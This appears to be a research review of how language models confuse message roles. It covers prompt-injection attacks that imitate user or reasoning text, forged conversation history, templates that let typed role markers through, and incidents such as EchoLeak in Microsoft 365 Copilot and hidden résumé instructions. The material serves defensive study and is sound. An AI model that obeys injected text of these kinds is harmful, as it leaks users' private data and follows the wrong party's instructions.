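Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion is linked to behaviour in 1,000 attacks on an agent running gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to a stranger. The command never changed, but the text around it imitated various roles in 212 different ways. The researchers measured the command's Userness before the model began its reply and grouped the attacks by that measurement. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

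Text that imitates a user might make a better attack for reasons other than its Userness, so the researchers also ran a regression that controlled for which role the surrounding text imitated. Each extra 10 points of Userness multiplied the odds of a successful attack by an estimated 1.8 (uncertainty range 1.4 to 2.4).

A second experiment used attacks that imitated the style of the model's own reasoning. When the researchers reworded the same arguments in ordinary prose, the average success rate across six models fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, success rose from 9% among the attempts that the model internally represented least strongly as reasoning to 90% among those it represented most strongly that way.

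*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted the role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and tested them on 2,000 attacks per model. It rated each detector by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless prompt, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

The role probes scored 0.82 and 0.80 on attacks that succeeded, but 0.63 and 0.76 on attacks that failed. A probe that only detected the presence of an attack should have done about equally well on both. A measure of how far the model's attention had shifted away from the user's instruction was a better predictor than the role probes, scoring 0.95 and 0.89 on successful attacks. These results are only loosely comparable with those of Ye and colleagues, because Gupta and Tembey measured how much the injected text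 registered as system text, not as user text.

### Position and system text

Position seems to matter for system text in the way that style matters for the other roles. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system message 100 tokens from the start. The probe for gpt-oss-20b assigned this message only about a 5% probability of being system text. It assigned a probability close to 100% to the unmarked text at the very beginning, which could come from any user or assistant turn. Even when the system message was in its usual place at the start, the probability fell quickly from one token to the next.

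This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that a model can learn to give priority to its first few tokens. It may also help explain why long system messages become less effective. In 160 conflicts between a system message and a user message, the ratio of the two role readings predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow, scoring 0.74 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Prompt length scored 0.59 as a predictor.

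Ye and colleagues measured the position effect in one model, and they expect it to depend heavily on how each model developer trains the system role. They moved gpt-oss's standard system message rather than a developer message, where a shop's refund rule would go, and their probes had no developer role.

Coming first also gives an instruction authority in only some models. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and varied their order, role and typed labels, collecting nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models. When two instructions were in one message, the first won 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When they were in separate messages, the first won 23% to 63% of the time. So if an application puts everything into one message, the order of the parts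 may largely decide which of two conflicting rules the model follows.

### Reading which instruction will win

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's reply would follow the system message or the user message when the two conflict, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, which usually follows the user message, the best probe was right 97% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes. The figures were 95% for Qwen2.5-7B and 93% for gpt-oss-20b.

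Models' own preferences, perhaps for plain English over JSON, make some conflicts easy to predict, so the 50% expected from guessing is too low a baseline. The researchers therefore trained another classifier that received only the type of conflict, the style of each message and which way round the instructions were. It reached 80% accuracy for Llama, so the activations added 17 percentage points.

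Even this baseline may be too low, because the classifier weighed each fact separately. A model that always prefers plain English will follow whichever message requires it, whether that is the system message or the user's. To predict this, a classifier must consider which instructions conflict together with which message contains each one, and this kind of classifier can't combine the two. Part of the 17 points could therefore reflect the model's preferences rather than a signal about whose instruction has won. In Qwen and gpt-oss, probes trained on one category of conflict averaged only 50% and 56% on other categories, so there may be no general "system wins" signal.

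These results seem at first to conflict with role confusion. If a model loses track of who is speaking, it is unclear how its activations could show whether it will follow the system or the user.

The probes measure different things at different points. Ye and colleagues' probe measures which role each piece of text resembles, while Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probe predicts the outcome of a conflict once the model has processed the whole prompt. The second probe could still predict the outcome if the model settled the conflict by position, forceful wording or a bias toward plain English. Most of the conflicts were also between messages that didn't imitate another source, whereas role confusion is greatest when a message's style doesn't match its role label. Both groups studied gpt-oss-20b, which benefits from a separate system role in an open conflict but still represents user-style text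 as user text inside tool markers.

### From readings to causes

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried to change the outcome by steering, which means adding numbers to the activations while the model writes. They trained probes on four kinds of conflict, averaged the probes' directions and shifted Llama's activations in that average direction at layer 12. Among coherent replies, the share that followed the system message rose from 13% to 53%.

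The share rose above 65% in six of the eight arrangements tested and stayed near zero in the other two. Some replies were counted as successes even though they didn't follow the instruction. For example, a checker for present tense tested only for past-tense verbs, so it passed a reply that had shifted into the future tense.

Steering also showed that a probe's accuracy reveals little about causes. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised system-following only to 16% and produced refusals and repetition. Three standard methods found directions that all predicted the outcome fairly well but were very different from one another, with average similarities between 0.02 and 0.30, where 1 means the same direction.

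The same doubt applies to role confusion. Mogford, a professional security tester, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b in a 2026 LessWrong post and got results in the same direction. Mogford then tested whether the probe is like a thermometer, which shows who has a fever but cures nobody when it is cooled.

Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the probe's reading but hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. Steering along a direction built specifically to change compliance hardly changed compliance either, so the method may have been too weak to reveal a causal role for the reasoning direction.

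Mogford next replaced the activations of attacks written in a reasoning style with those of their plain versions. The attacks' success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size had as much effect. It also counts against the causal account that about 95% of the internal difference between the two versions lay outside the probe's role directions, and that the probe no longer predicted success among attacks written in the same style. These results are all based on only 16 questions, so they are weak evidence.

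In a comment on Mogford's post, one of the original authors agreed that the probe's directions measure role perception and don't control it. The author bases the causal claim on the agent experiment. In that experiment, the command stayed the same and the probe reading came before the reply, so success couldn't have caused the reading. Any hidden third factor would have to vary with the true markers, respond to imitation and drive compliance, and the author considers such a factor to be the same thing as role.

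The argument assumes that the surrounding text affects an attack's success only by changing the command's perceived role. Text that imitates a user message might also make a command stand out from the rest of a web page, which could make it succeed more often whatever its perceived role. The rewording experiment shows that style causes attacks to succeed, but it doesn't establish that style does so through the quantity the probes measure.

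*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested interventions on smaller models and defined role by the task rather than the message label. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction if the user wants it carried out, but data if the user wants a summary of a note that contains it. Probes distinguished the two with a score of 0.92 on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when quotation marks suggested the wrong answer.

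Next they took pairs of requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and swapped only the part of the activations that lay along the role direction. This changed the chosen tool in 82% to 98% of cases in layers 18 to 22 of Qwen, but never in layers 8 to 16. The result is odd because both requests were genuine instructions and differed only in the tool they needed. The direction therefore affects the choice of tool in later layers, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of role.

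Steering along the role direction did little against realistic attacks. In the workplace chat setting of AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks for testing agents, attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time, and steering left that rate almost unchanged. Steering along a direction computed from successful and failed attacks in the same setting lowered it to 21.2%. Such directions transferred poorly to other sources of text, and on Llama a fixed direction gave no protection against attackers who adapted.

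### Role labels in stronger models

The four models that Ye and colleagues probed have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the others discussed here are no larger. Outsiders can't read the activations of the leading closed models. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell note that their method needs roles that a linear probe can separate. Every model they tried separated user from assistant text well, but fewer separated private reasoning. Most of the detailed results come from gpt-oss-20b, an unusually convenient subject because it separated all the roles especially well. The three researchers add that leading closed models now mostly resist imitations of their reasoning, perhaps because they have learned to give less weight to reasoning-like text in general.

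Role labels still affect the behaviour of strong models. In Fisher's small test, for example, Claude Opus 5 obeyed a user but not a tool. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that this difference can disappear when tool output imitates both the style and the message boundaries of a user. Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of a set of malicious tasks when a real user requested them, and 29.7% when they came from such tool output. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 65.5% and 43.2%, so the label still gave some protection. The attacker in these tests could insert any text, whereas some real tools would filter it.

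They also had models identify which messages were tool results in conversations that contained either misleading content or imitated boundaries. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever misled by the content but often failed on imitated boundaries. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Ye and colleagues' finding that style outweighs markers therefore does not hold for every model.

Edelman and colleagues blame shortcuts learned in training, much as Wang and colleagues did, because in normal conversations style and typed structure reveal a message's role about as well as the reserved tokens do. They built a tiny model to study this. Training it against misleading style made it rely on boundaries instead, but did not teach it to tell real boundaries from imitations.

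Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on whole conversations made of random tokens, while Ye and colleagues had used single passages. The new probes detected imitation of the user better than the best of more than 100 versions of the older design, which suggests that the earlier probes were less precise than they could have been. The new probes also separated attacks from harmless cases almost perfectly, but they can't detect an attack that doesn't imitate another role.

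This kind of detection compares the probe's reading with the role the software declared. If the lamp shop sends the warranty page as a tool message and the probe reads part of it as user text, the mismatch is a warning. If the shop pastes the page into the user message, the declared role is already "user", so that reading produces no mismatch.

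## Experiments on conversation history as separate turns or one transcript

The model has no memory between calls, so the prompt has to include the earlier conversation, either as separate turns with assigned roles or as one transcript.

### Four ways to carry a conversation

The lamp shop's customer asked about delivery, got an answer and then asked about a return. The shop's software can send the second question along with the earlier messages as a list. If the provider stores the earlier messages, the software can send only the new message and an identifier, and the provider rebuilds the list. The software can instead paste the exchange into one user message as a transcript. It can also replace older turns with a summary, usually because the conversation is getting too long for the model.

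| How the history reaches the model | What remains of who said what | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List resent by the application | A role for every message | Proof that the stated party wrote it |
| List held by the provider | The same roles, in a record outside the client's control | A copy for the shop, unless it keeps its own |
| Transcript in one message | Typed speaker labels | Separate roles, since all the text is user text |
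| Summary | Whatever the summariser mentions | Exact words, and often their source |

### The same history in both formats

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, compared separate turns with a transcript of the same text. Their test requires a model to call the right tools over several turns. One version formatted the history with the model's own chat template. The other put the whole history, including tool output and the model's earlier reasoning, in a single user message, with typed tags to mark the speakers.

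Three Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored about 6–8% better when given the conversation history as separate turns than as one transcript. These are averages of three runs, and chance differences between runs reached only about 3%, so the format probably caused the improvement.

A test of factual answers gave a more mixed result. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, asked models questions about medicine, finance and law after one to four related questions. Joining the earlier turns and the final question into one prompt produced answers with more correct facts than either separate turns or the final question alone. The answers also contained more false claims. The researchers suspect that separate turns make models more cautious and wordy. Tool use may benefit more from separate turns because the model has to track which call produced which result and was trained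 on calls and results in that format.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for joining text. The researchers took 600 tasks that each fit in one message, such as writing code or solving a school maths problem, and split each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. The answer is five hours, but a model that hasn't yet been told about the melting would get three.

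Fifteen models attempted the tasks in three conditions:

- The full condition used the original message.
- The joined condition listed the pieces as bullet points in one message.
- In the spread-out condition, another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, and the tested model replied each time.

On average, models scored 95.1% as high on joined requests as on full ones, so splitting and rewording the tasks did little harm. Spreading the same details over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39% from the full condition. The results for GPT-4.1 are typical.

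| Task | Full | Joined | Spread over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The drop occurred even though a model in the spread-out condition could answer wrongly, receive another detail and try again until it answered correctly or the details ran out.

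Each model attempted each task ten times per condition, which let the researchers separate ability from reliability. The score at the 90th percentile, close to a model's best attempt, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause this loss of reliability.

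In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the full and spread-out conditions on newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. Both newer models still have the problem, but less badly. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, since GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study. Li and colleagues also left out the joined condition, so their experiment doesn't show how much joining would help the 2026 models.

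### Late details and premature answers

The 39% drop isn't the effect of role separation. In the spread-out condition, details arrive late and the final prompt also contains the model's earlier replies, including any wrong guesses, while the joined message contains no replies.

Laban and colleagues partly separated these effects by adding a final user message that repeated every detail. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the joined details without the earlier conversation. The latest user message contained every detail in both cases, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier conversation.

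Several experiments suggest that the replies in that conversation are a cause. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced a Qwen model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length, but kept the turns and role markers. The model's next-word probabilities moved closer to those it computed for the full request.

Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations, which raised the average score by only 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tool calls but fell by 13.3 on code, where earlier replies may contain useful work. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since repeated runs sometimes gave different results even at the least random setting.

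The quality of the earlier replies matters too. In *KnowMT-Bench*, researchers replaced a small Qwen model's earlier answers to 100 finance questions with answers they had checked. The model then did better than when it received only the final question. Length alone seems to matter less. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) reports that long but irrelevant history did little harm, while three related coding requests worked much better in one prompt than over three turns.

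*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers another explanation, that models misjudge what a particular user means. In that paper, rewriting the user's input recovered much of the lost performance. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that misreads an incomplete request is likely to write a misleading reply.

Training can remove most of the loss without changing the format. Lin and colleagues trained a model on conversations while a frozen copy of it received the full request. For each token of the final answer, they minimised

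loss = KL( p(next token | conversation) ‖ p₀(next token | full request) )

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the frozen copy, and KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 when they match. On maths problems spread over several turns, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, while accuracy on full requests stayed at 90.2%.

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught five models to wait for missing details, then used a similar method. The models had lost at least 31% of their performance when details were spread across turns. After training, they reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance on maths. They still received the conversation as separate turns, so this format doesn't necessarily cause the loss.

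The lamp shop can therefore get the benefit of joining messages without giving up roles. If a customer mentions the order number, the fault and the delivery date in separate messages, the software can combine these details into one user message and leave out the assistant's earlier replies. The refund rule stays in the system message. This works badly if the customer refers to something the assistant said, such as "the second option", because the software has removed the text the model needs.

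### Following rules in long conversations

A refund rule also has to hold throughout a conversation. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 500 system messages based on real ones, each followed by five user messages. GPT-4o followed 87.1% of the individual rules, and 76.4% of its replies followed every relevant rule. Its stability score, the average share of the conversation it completed before its first failure, was 54.4%.

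That last figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse as the conversation went on. If each reply independently had probability p of following every rule, the expected stability score would be

(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5

For p = 76.4%, that is about 48%. A model that never got worse could therefore have an even lower score than GPT-4o.

More recent studies disagree about whether compliance declines. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found in *SEQUOR* that accuracy fell by more than 11% over long conversations when models had one rule to follow, and by more than 40% when they had several. Those rules came from users, not system messages. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports no effect of length between 4 and 10 user turns. It estimates a gain of 0.53 points per turn (standard error 0.46), so a loss of more than about 0.4 points per turn is unlikely. However, the tasks differed between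 lengths, and ten turns may be too few for a decline to appear.

Results also depend on the model. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes tests in which a user sets a rule, talks about other things and then makes a request to which the rule applies. Most models were stable, with one clear exception. A model could also state the rule correctly and break it one turn later. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports a similar gap between restating rules and following them. Asking the shop's assistant to repeat its refund policy is therefore a poor test of whether it will apply the policy.

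Reminding a model of its rules may help it follow them. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B began to exceed a word limit in its second reply, then kept to it again after a reminder before the fourth. GPT-4.1 kept to the limit throughout. These studies don't compare separate turns with a transcript, so they don't show which format preserves a rule for longer. The position effect that Ye and colleagues found with their probes doesn't answer this question either, because the system message stays in the same place as a conversation grows.

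### Who wrote the earlier turns

Role separation doesn't prove who wrote the messages that a client supplies. If the shop's chat page keeps the conversation in the customer's browser and sends it back with every question, a customer could alter that copy to add an assistant message that approves the refund. The chat template would put genuine reserved tokens around the false message, because it formats whatever is in the list.

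A model can't check from memory whether it wrote the earlier replies attributed to it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced GPT-5.2's earlier replies with unrelated filler. In one conversation, the model apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, although it hadn't written that text.

People also have legitimate reasons to edit conversation history. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) presents an interface that lets users have a model rewrite, delete or add earlier messages. The edited messages have ordinary role labels, so the labels don't distinguish them from the originals.

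The simplest remedy is to keep the history where the customer can't edit it. The shop can store it on its own server, which protects it from customers but not from the shop. If the provider stores the replies as the model produces them and doesn't allow changes, the shop can't rewrite them either.

If the history has to pass through the client, the provider can sign it. For each message, it computes a short code with a secret key:

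code = MAC(key; conversation, turn number, role, text, previous code)

Only someone with the key can compute a message authentication code (MAC). When the history comes back, the provider recomputes the codes, and any altered message produces a mismatch. Including the conversation and the previous code in each computation stops someone from moving a genuine reply into another conversation or removing a turn from the middle. Someone could still cut off the latest turns, so the provider also needs to record the conversation's length.

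Current interfaces attach protected data to some of a model's output. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) lists encrypted content in OpenAI's reasoning items, signatures on Anthropic's reasoning blocks and a "thoughtSignature" in Gemini's interface. A signature on private reasoning protects the visible reply next to it only if the provider includes that reply when computing the signature.

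Neither storage nor signatures make the content trustworthy. If the assistant repeated a false claim from a doctored warranty page, a valid signature would prove only that the assistant wrote the reply.

### When a summary replaces the turns

Agents that work for hours produce too much history to resend. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, gives a typical procedure. Before each step, the software checks whether

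tokens in history ≥ ρ × W

where W is the space available and ρ is a chosen fraction of it. If so, the model writes a summary and the software discards the turns in between. The system message, the task and the summary remain, which cuts the history by 90–96%.

A summary may leave out something that matters later, because the model writes it before the next question arrives. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex, Claude Code and several other agents build each new summary on the last one, so repeated summarising can only lose more detail. An agent can recover it only if the software has kept the original.

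Summaries often work well despite this. Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary, and a judging model often preferred the resulting answers to those based on the full history. In *KnowMT-Bench*, summarising the history raised Qwen2.5-32B's factual score from 22.1 to 24.1, but also raised its score for false claims from 3.1 to 3.3. *MT-OSC* (2026) also reports that condensed history improved or largely maintained performance.

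Agent software differs in how much it tells the model about a summary. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the text Codex uses to introduce a summary, which attributes it to another language model. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), Claude Code's introduction also warns that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. A third agent, OpenClaw, instructs the summariser to keep track of which user said what, according to the instructions reproduced in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026). The summariser is a model and may still mix up the speakers despite this instruction.

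Summaries create a security risk because they can change the authority of outside text. The warranty page's instruction to recommend the repair service had no authority as tool output. If the summary lists that instruction as a remaining step and the software puts the summary in a user message, the instruction gains the user's authority. An attacker wouldn't need to imitate a role marker, because the agent software would have relabelled the text.

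None of these studies measured how often such instructions survive summarising or how often models then follow them, so the size of the risk is unknown. A cautious design would record the source of each statement in the summary, put outside material in a message without authority and keep the original turns. The shop's software could also copy the refund rule word for word into every new prompt, so the rule never depends on a summary.

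## Role errors and incidents in deployed applications

In most laboratory tests, researchers attach the role labels, so the labels are correct. In a deployed application, application code fills in the message content, a chat template adds the role markers, a serving library turns the result into tokens, and agent software decides what to carry into the next call. A mistake at any of these steps can give text the wrong role, and a model that prioritizes instructions by role will then follow the wrong party's instructions.

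### Web-style escaping in prompt templates

Developers usually write a prompt as fixed instructions with an empty slot, which a templating engine fills with the customer's text. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel toolkit supports prompt templates written for Handlebars, a popular engine that programmers first used for web pages. Handlebars can insert text unchanged or escape it by replacing characters that have a special meaning in web code, such as angle brackets and quotation marks, with harmless codes. Its documentation presents this as the safe default because escaping stops visitors from adding working code to a web page.

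Escaping angle brackets might protect a prompt by accident, because many role markers contain them. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) first checked this without a model by counting how many markers from six common styles survived escaping. None survived in the three styles that use only angle brackets (ChatML, Llama 3's format and XML-style tags). Two of six survived in Llama 2's format, and all survived in the two styles that use Markdown headings or typed speaker names. Escaping doesn't change those headings or names, so a developer who uses them and keeps the safe default gets no protection and no warning.

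Rashidi then tested four models on 16 scenarios, such as summarising a document or sorting email. In each, the developer's instructions contained a secret code, and the slot contained text meant to make the model either drop its task and print a particular word or reveal the code. Rashidi tested every scenario with each marker style and with no markers, both escaped and unescaped, running each combination three times. Including some harmless runs for comparison, there were 5,760 trials. The table shows the attack success rates.

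| Model | Dropped its task, unescaped | Dropped its task, escaped | Revealed the code, unescaped | Revealed the code, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Escaping made the clearest difference to GPT-4o mini, but only with the marker styles that escaping alters. It cut the rate at which the model dropped its task from 56% to 12% with Llama 3's markers and from 94% to 75% with XML-style tags. The rate stayed at 88% with Markdown headings and at 100% with typed speaker names. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually obeyed attacks that contained no markers, so escaping could do little to protect it.

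The three runs used identical prompts at the least random setting, so the second and third add little information. If each prompt counts once, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 6-point fall could be due to chance, while GPT-4o mini's 14-point fall probably isn't.

Attacks without markers made GPT-4o mini drop its task 88% of the time, compared with only 15% for attacks with unescaped ChatML markers. Rashidi suggests that the model doesn't accept ChatML markers typed inside a message. But the developer's instructions also had ChatML markers in the trials with unescaped markers, which may have made the model follow those instructions more closely.

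Rashidi put the whole prompt, including the developer's instructions, into one user message. The markers therefore reached the models as ordinary text, and the developer's instructions had no higher rank than the attack. Rashidi expects escaping to matter more where serving software would turn a typed marker into a reserved token. The study didn't test a design in which the developer sends separate messages and uses templates only to write their content. The boundaries would then no longer depend on which characters Handlebars replaces.

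Escaping can also alter harmless text. The surname O'Brien, for example, reaches the model with a code in place of the apostrophe, which most models can probably still read. Rashidi recommends leaving escaping on but not relying on it.

### Reserved tokens and mismatched templates

A serving library, the software that runs a model and answers requests to it, keeps typed markers as ordinary text only if it tokenizes each message's content before adding the real markers. If it joins everything into one string and then tokenizes that string with reserved-token recognition on, it can't distinguish its own markers from a customer's, because both are the same characters.

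A library can also reject any message that contains a marker, which is simple but annoys people who want to discuss chat templates. Deleting the markers, as StruQ's filter does, changes the customer's text.

Developers who run their own models can check this with a test message that contains a marker. In a format with one opening token per message, the lamp shop's six messages and the opened reply should produce seven opening tokens, provided the template adds no messages of its own. If there are eight, the library has treated the typed marker as real. Developers who use a hosted model can't count the tokens and have to rely on the provider.

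Another problem occurs when the software formats a conversation with a different model's chat template. The tokenizer usually has no reserved tokens for that template's markers, so it splits them into ordinary tokens. The model then receives the markers as plain text, which it may never have learned to use as labels. It may also fail to produce the stop token that the software checks for, and go on to write the customer's next message. The mistake can go unnoticed because often nothing crashes and the replies only get worse.

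A mismatched template probably weakens security too. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, typed labels protected less well against imitation than reserved tokens, even though the model had trained on those labels. A model with a mismatched template could be even less protected.

Correct handling of reserved tokens is not a complete defense, because forged markers in tool output have raised attack success in published tests, including those by Edelman and colleagues.

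### When agent software assigns the wrong role

When agent software rebuilds a model's context, it can relabel outside text as a user or system message. For example, a summary can turn a web page's instruction into part of a user message. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that all six coding agents they tested could relabel text this way, which led models that respected roles to obey the wrong party.

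Training on the instruction hierarchy can't correct this error and may make it worse, because that training teaches the model to rely on the role label, which is wrong here. The agent software should fix it by keeping the original source attached to the text and never giving a copy more authority than the original had. If the lamp shop's assistant passes part of the warranty page to a second assistant, the second assistant should still receive it as outside material.

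### More sources than roles

Even correct role labels can be too coarse to separate sources with different levels of authority. In a group chat, the administrator, moderators and ordinary members may all have the user role. A coding agent may take instructions from a company-wide settings file, a project file and an add-on written by a stranger. If the lamp shop's owner, branch manager and trainee all write to the same assistant, their messages share a role, although the owner should be able to overrule the others.

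Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, propose giving each instruction its own rank. The group, based at Johns Hopkins University, writes the prompt as

x′ = M ∘ f(I₁, v₁) ∘ f(I₂, v₂) ∘ … ∘ f(Iₙ, vₙ)

where ∘ joins pieces of text, Iⱼ is an instruction, vⱼ is its rank, and f puts typed tags with the rank around the instruction. M explains the rule at the start, for example that rank 1 beats rank 5. The usual ranking of roles still applies first, and the new ranks settle conflicts within a role. The shop's software could give the owner rank 1, the manager rank 2 and the trainee rank 3.

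To test whether current models can use such ranks, the researchers wrote 853 tasks without any attacks. In 427 of them, a model has to solve a short programming problem while following 12 style rules, some of which conflict, such as two-space and four-space indentation. Each of these tasks has up to 12 ranks, and on average six of its rules prevail. The other 426 tasks add conflicting instructions, with up to seven ranks, to prompts from 46 real-world agents. The researchers assigned ranks at random, so a model couldn't guess which instruction prevailed from its content or position.

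Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most tasks correctly, at 42.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 39.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 33.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 25.3%. Based on human checks of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a score of at least about 80% is possible.

These scores are lower than the models' success rates on individual rules because one broken rule fails the whole task. If a model independently followed each of six prevailing rules 92% of the time, it would follow all six in about 61% of tasks (0.92⁶). GPT-5.4 scored almost exactly that on the programming tasks when it reasoned at length, up from 15.5% when it didn't reason first. The stricter score still matters to a company that needs every rule to hold.

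More ranks did make the programming tasks harder. The researchers went from six ranks without conflicts to 12 ranks with up to 11 conflicts, while keeping the number of prevailing rules constant. Every model they tested scored lower, by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points. The harder version also contained more instructions in total, so conflicts may not explain the entire drop.

The models were also sensitive to how the prompt expressed the ranks. Replacing ranks with scores, where the higher number wins, lowered accuracy on the programming tasks by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Opus 4.6 but raised it by 5.9 for one Qwen model. Changing the scores by at most 3, without changing their order, reversed the result on 16.4% of GPT-5.4's tasks. Some of those reversals may be random variation between runs.

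The ranks have the same weakness as other typed labels, since anyone whose text enters the prompt could type a high-ranking tag. The researchers acknowledge this and assume that trusted software assigns the ranks. They also put all of a task's conflicting instructions in one message, so the results don't show whether a model trained with more genuine roles would do better.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

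Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a worker's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security privately reported to Microsoft a flaw that Aim later named EchoLeak. An outsider could send the worker an email that caused Copilot to disclose internal information to the sender if Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question. The worker didn't have to click on anything. According to Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, the flaw could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and the documents it had fetched.

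Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and both companies made it public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE also gives 9.3 in its record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, so EchoLeak is a demonstration by researchers on a real product.

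Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the EchoLeak attack as the first known case in which prompt injection extracted data from an AI system in commercial use. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considers it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The main novelty seems to be that the attack doesn't require a click.

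The public accounts describe what Copilot's context contained, but not whether the email arrived as tool output, as part of a user message or in some other form, or what markers surrounded it. Reddy and Gujral argue that strict separation could have blocked the attack, and that software should never join outside emails directly to a user's question and internal documents. The recommendation is reasonable, but without the actual prompt nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether Copilot was already separating them. The tags Reddy and Gujral suggest would also be weak boundaries if they consisted of ordinary text.

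More is known about the safeguards around the model. The demonstration bypassed a classifier meant to detect prompt injection, and controls on links and connections to outside websites. Willison attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak, whatever the prompt format. Aim Security notes that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external email, though Copilot then can't use a supplier's message to answer a question about a delivery.

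Researchers demonstrated a similar flaw, Shadowleak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to a Gmail account. They reported it in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The attack sent data from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, so the employer's own monitoring might not have detected it.

### Hidden text in real résumés

Job seekers have also tried prompt injection. Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a 2025 paper from the job site Indeed, describe real résumés containing text hidden from human recruiters and addressed to any AI that might read them. They don't report how common such résumés are or whether the hidden text ever worked. The people who wrote it may not have known whether a language model would read it, or in what format.

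The prompt format in the researchers' own experiments is public. They asked five OpenAI models to rate how well a résumé met each of an employer's criteria, on a scale where 0 meant no evidence. They put the job description and résumé at the end of the system message, in a separate user message or in a tool message. They added ten injected texts to the résumés and counted an attack as successful if it caused a statistically significant fall in the share of zeros. Each test used the same 50 pairs of jobs and applicants, with 485 criteria in total.

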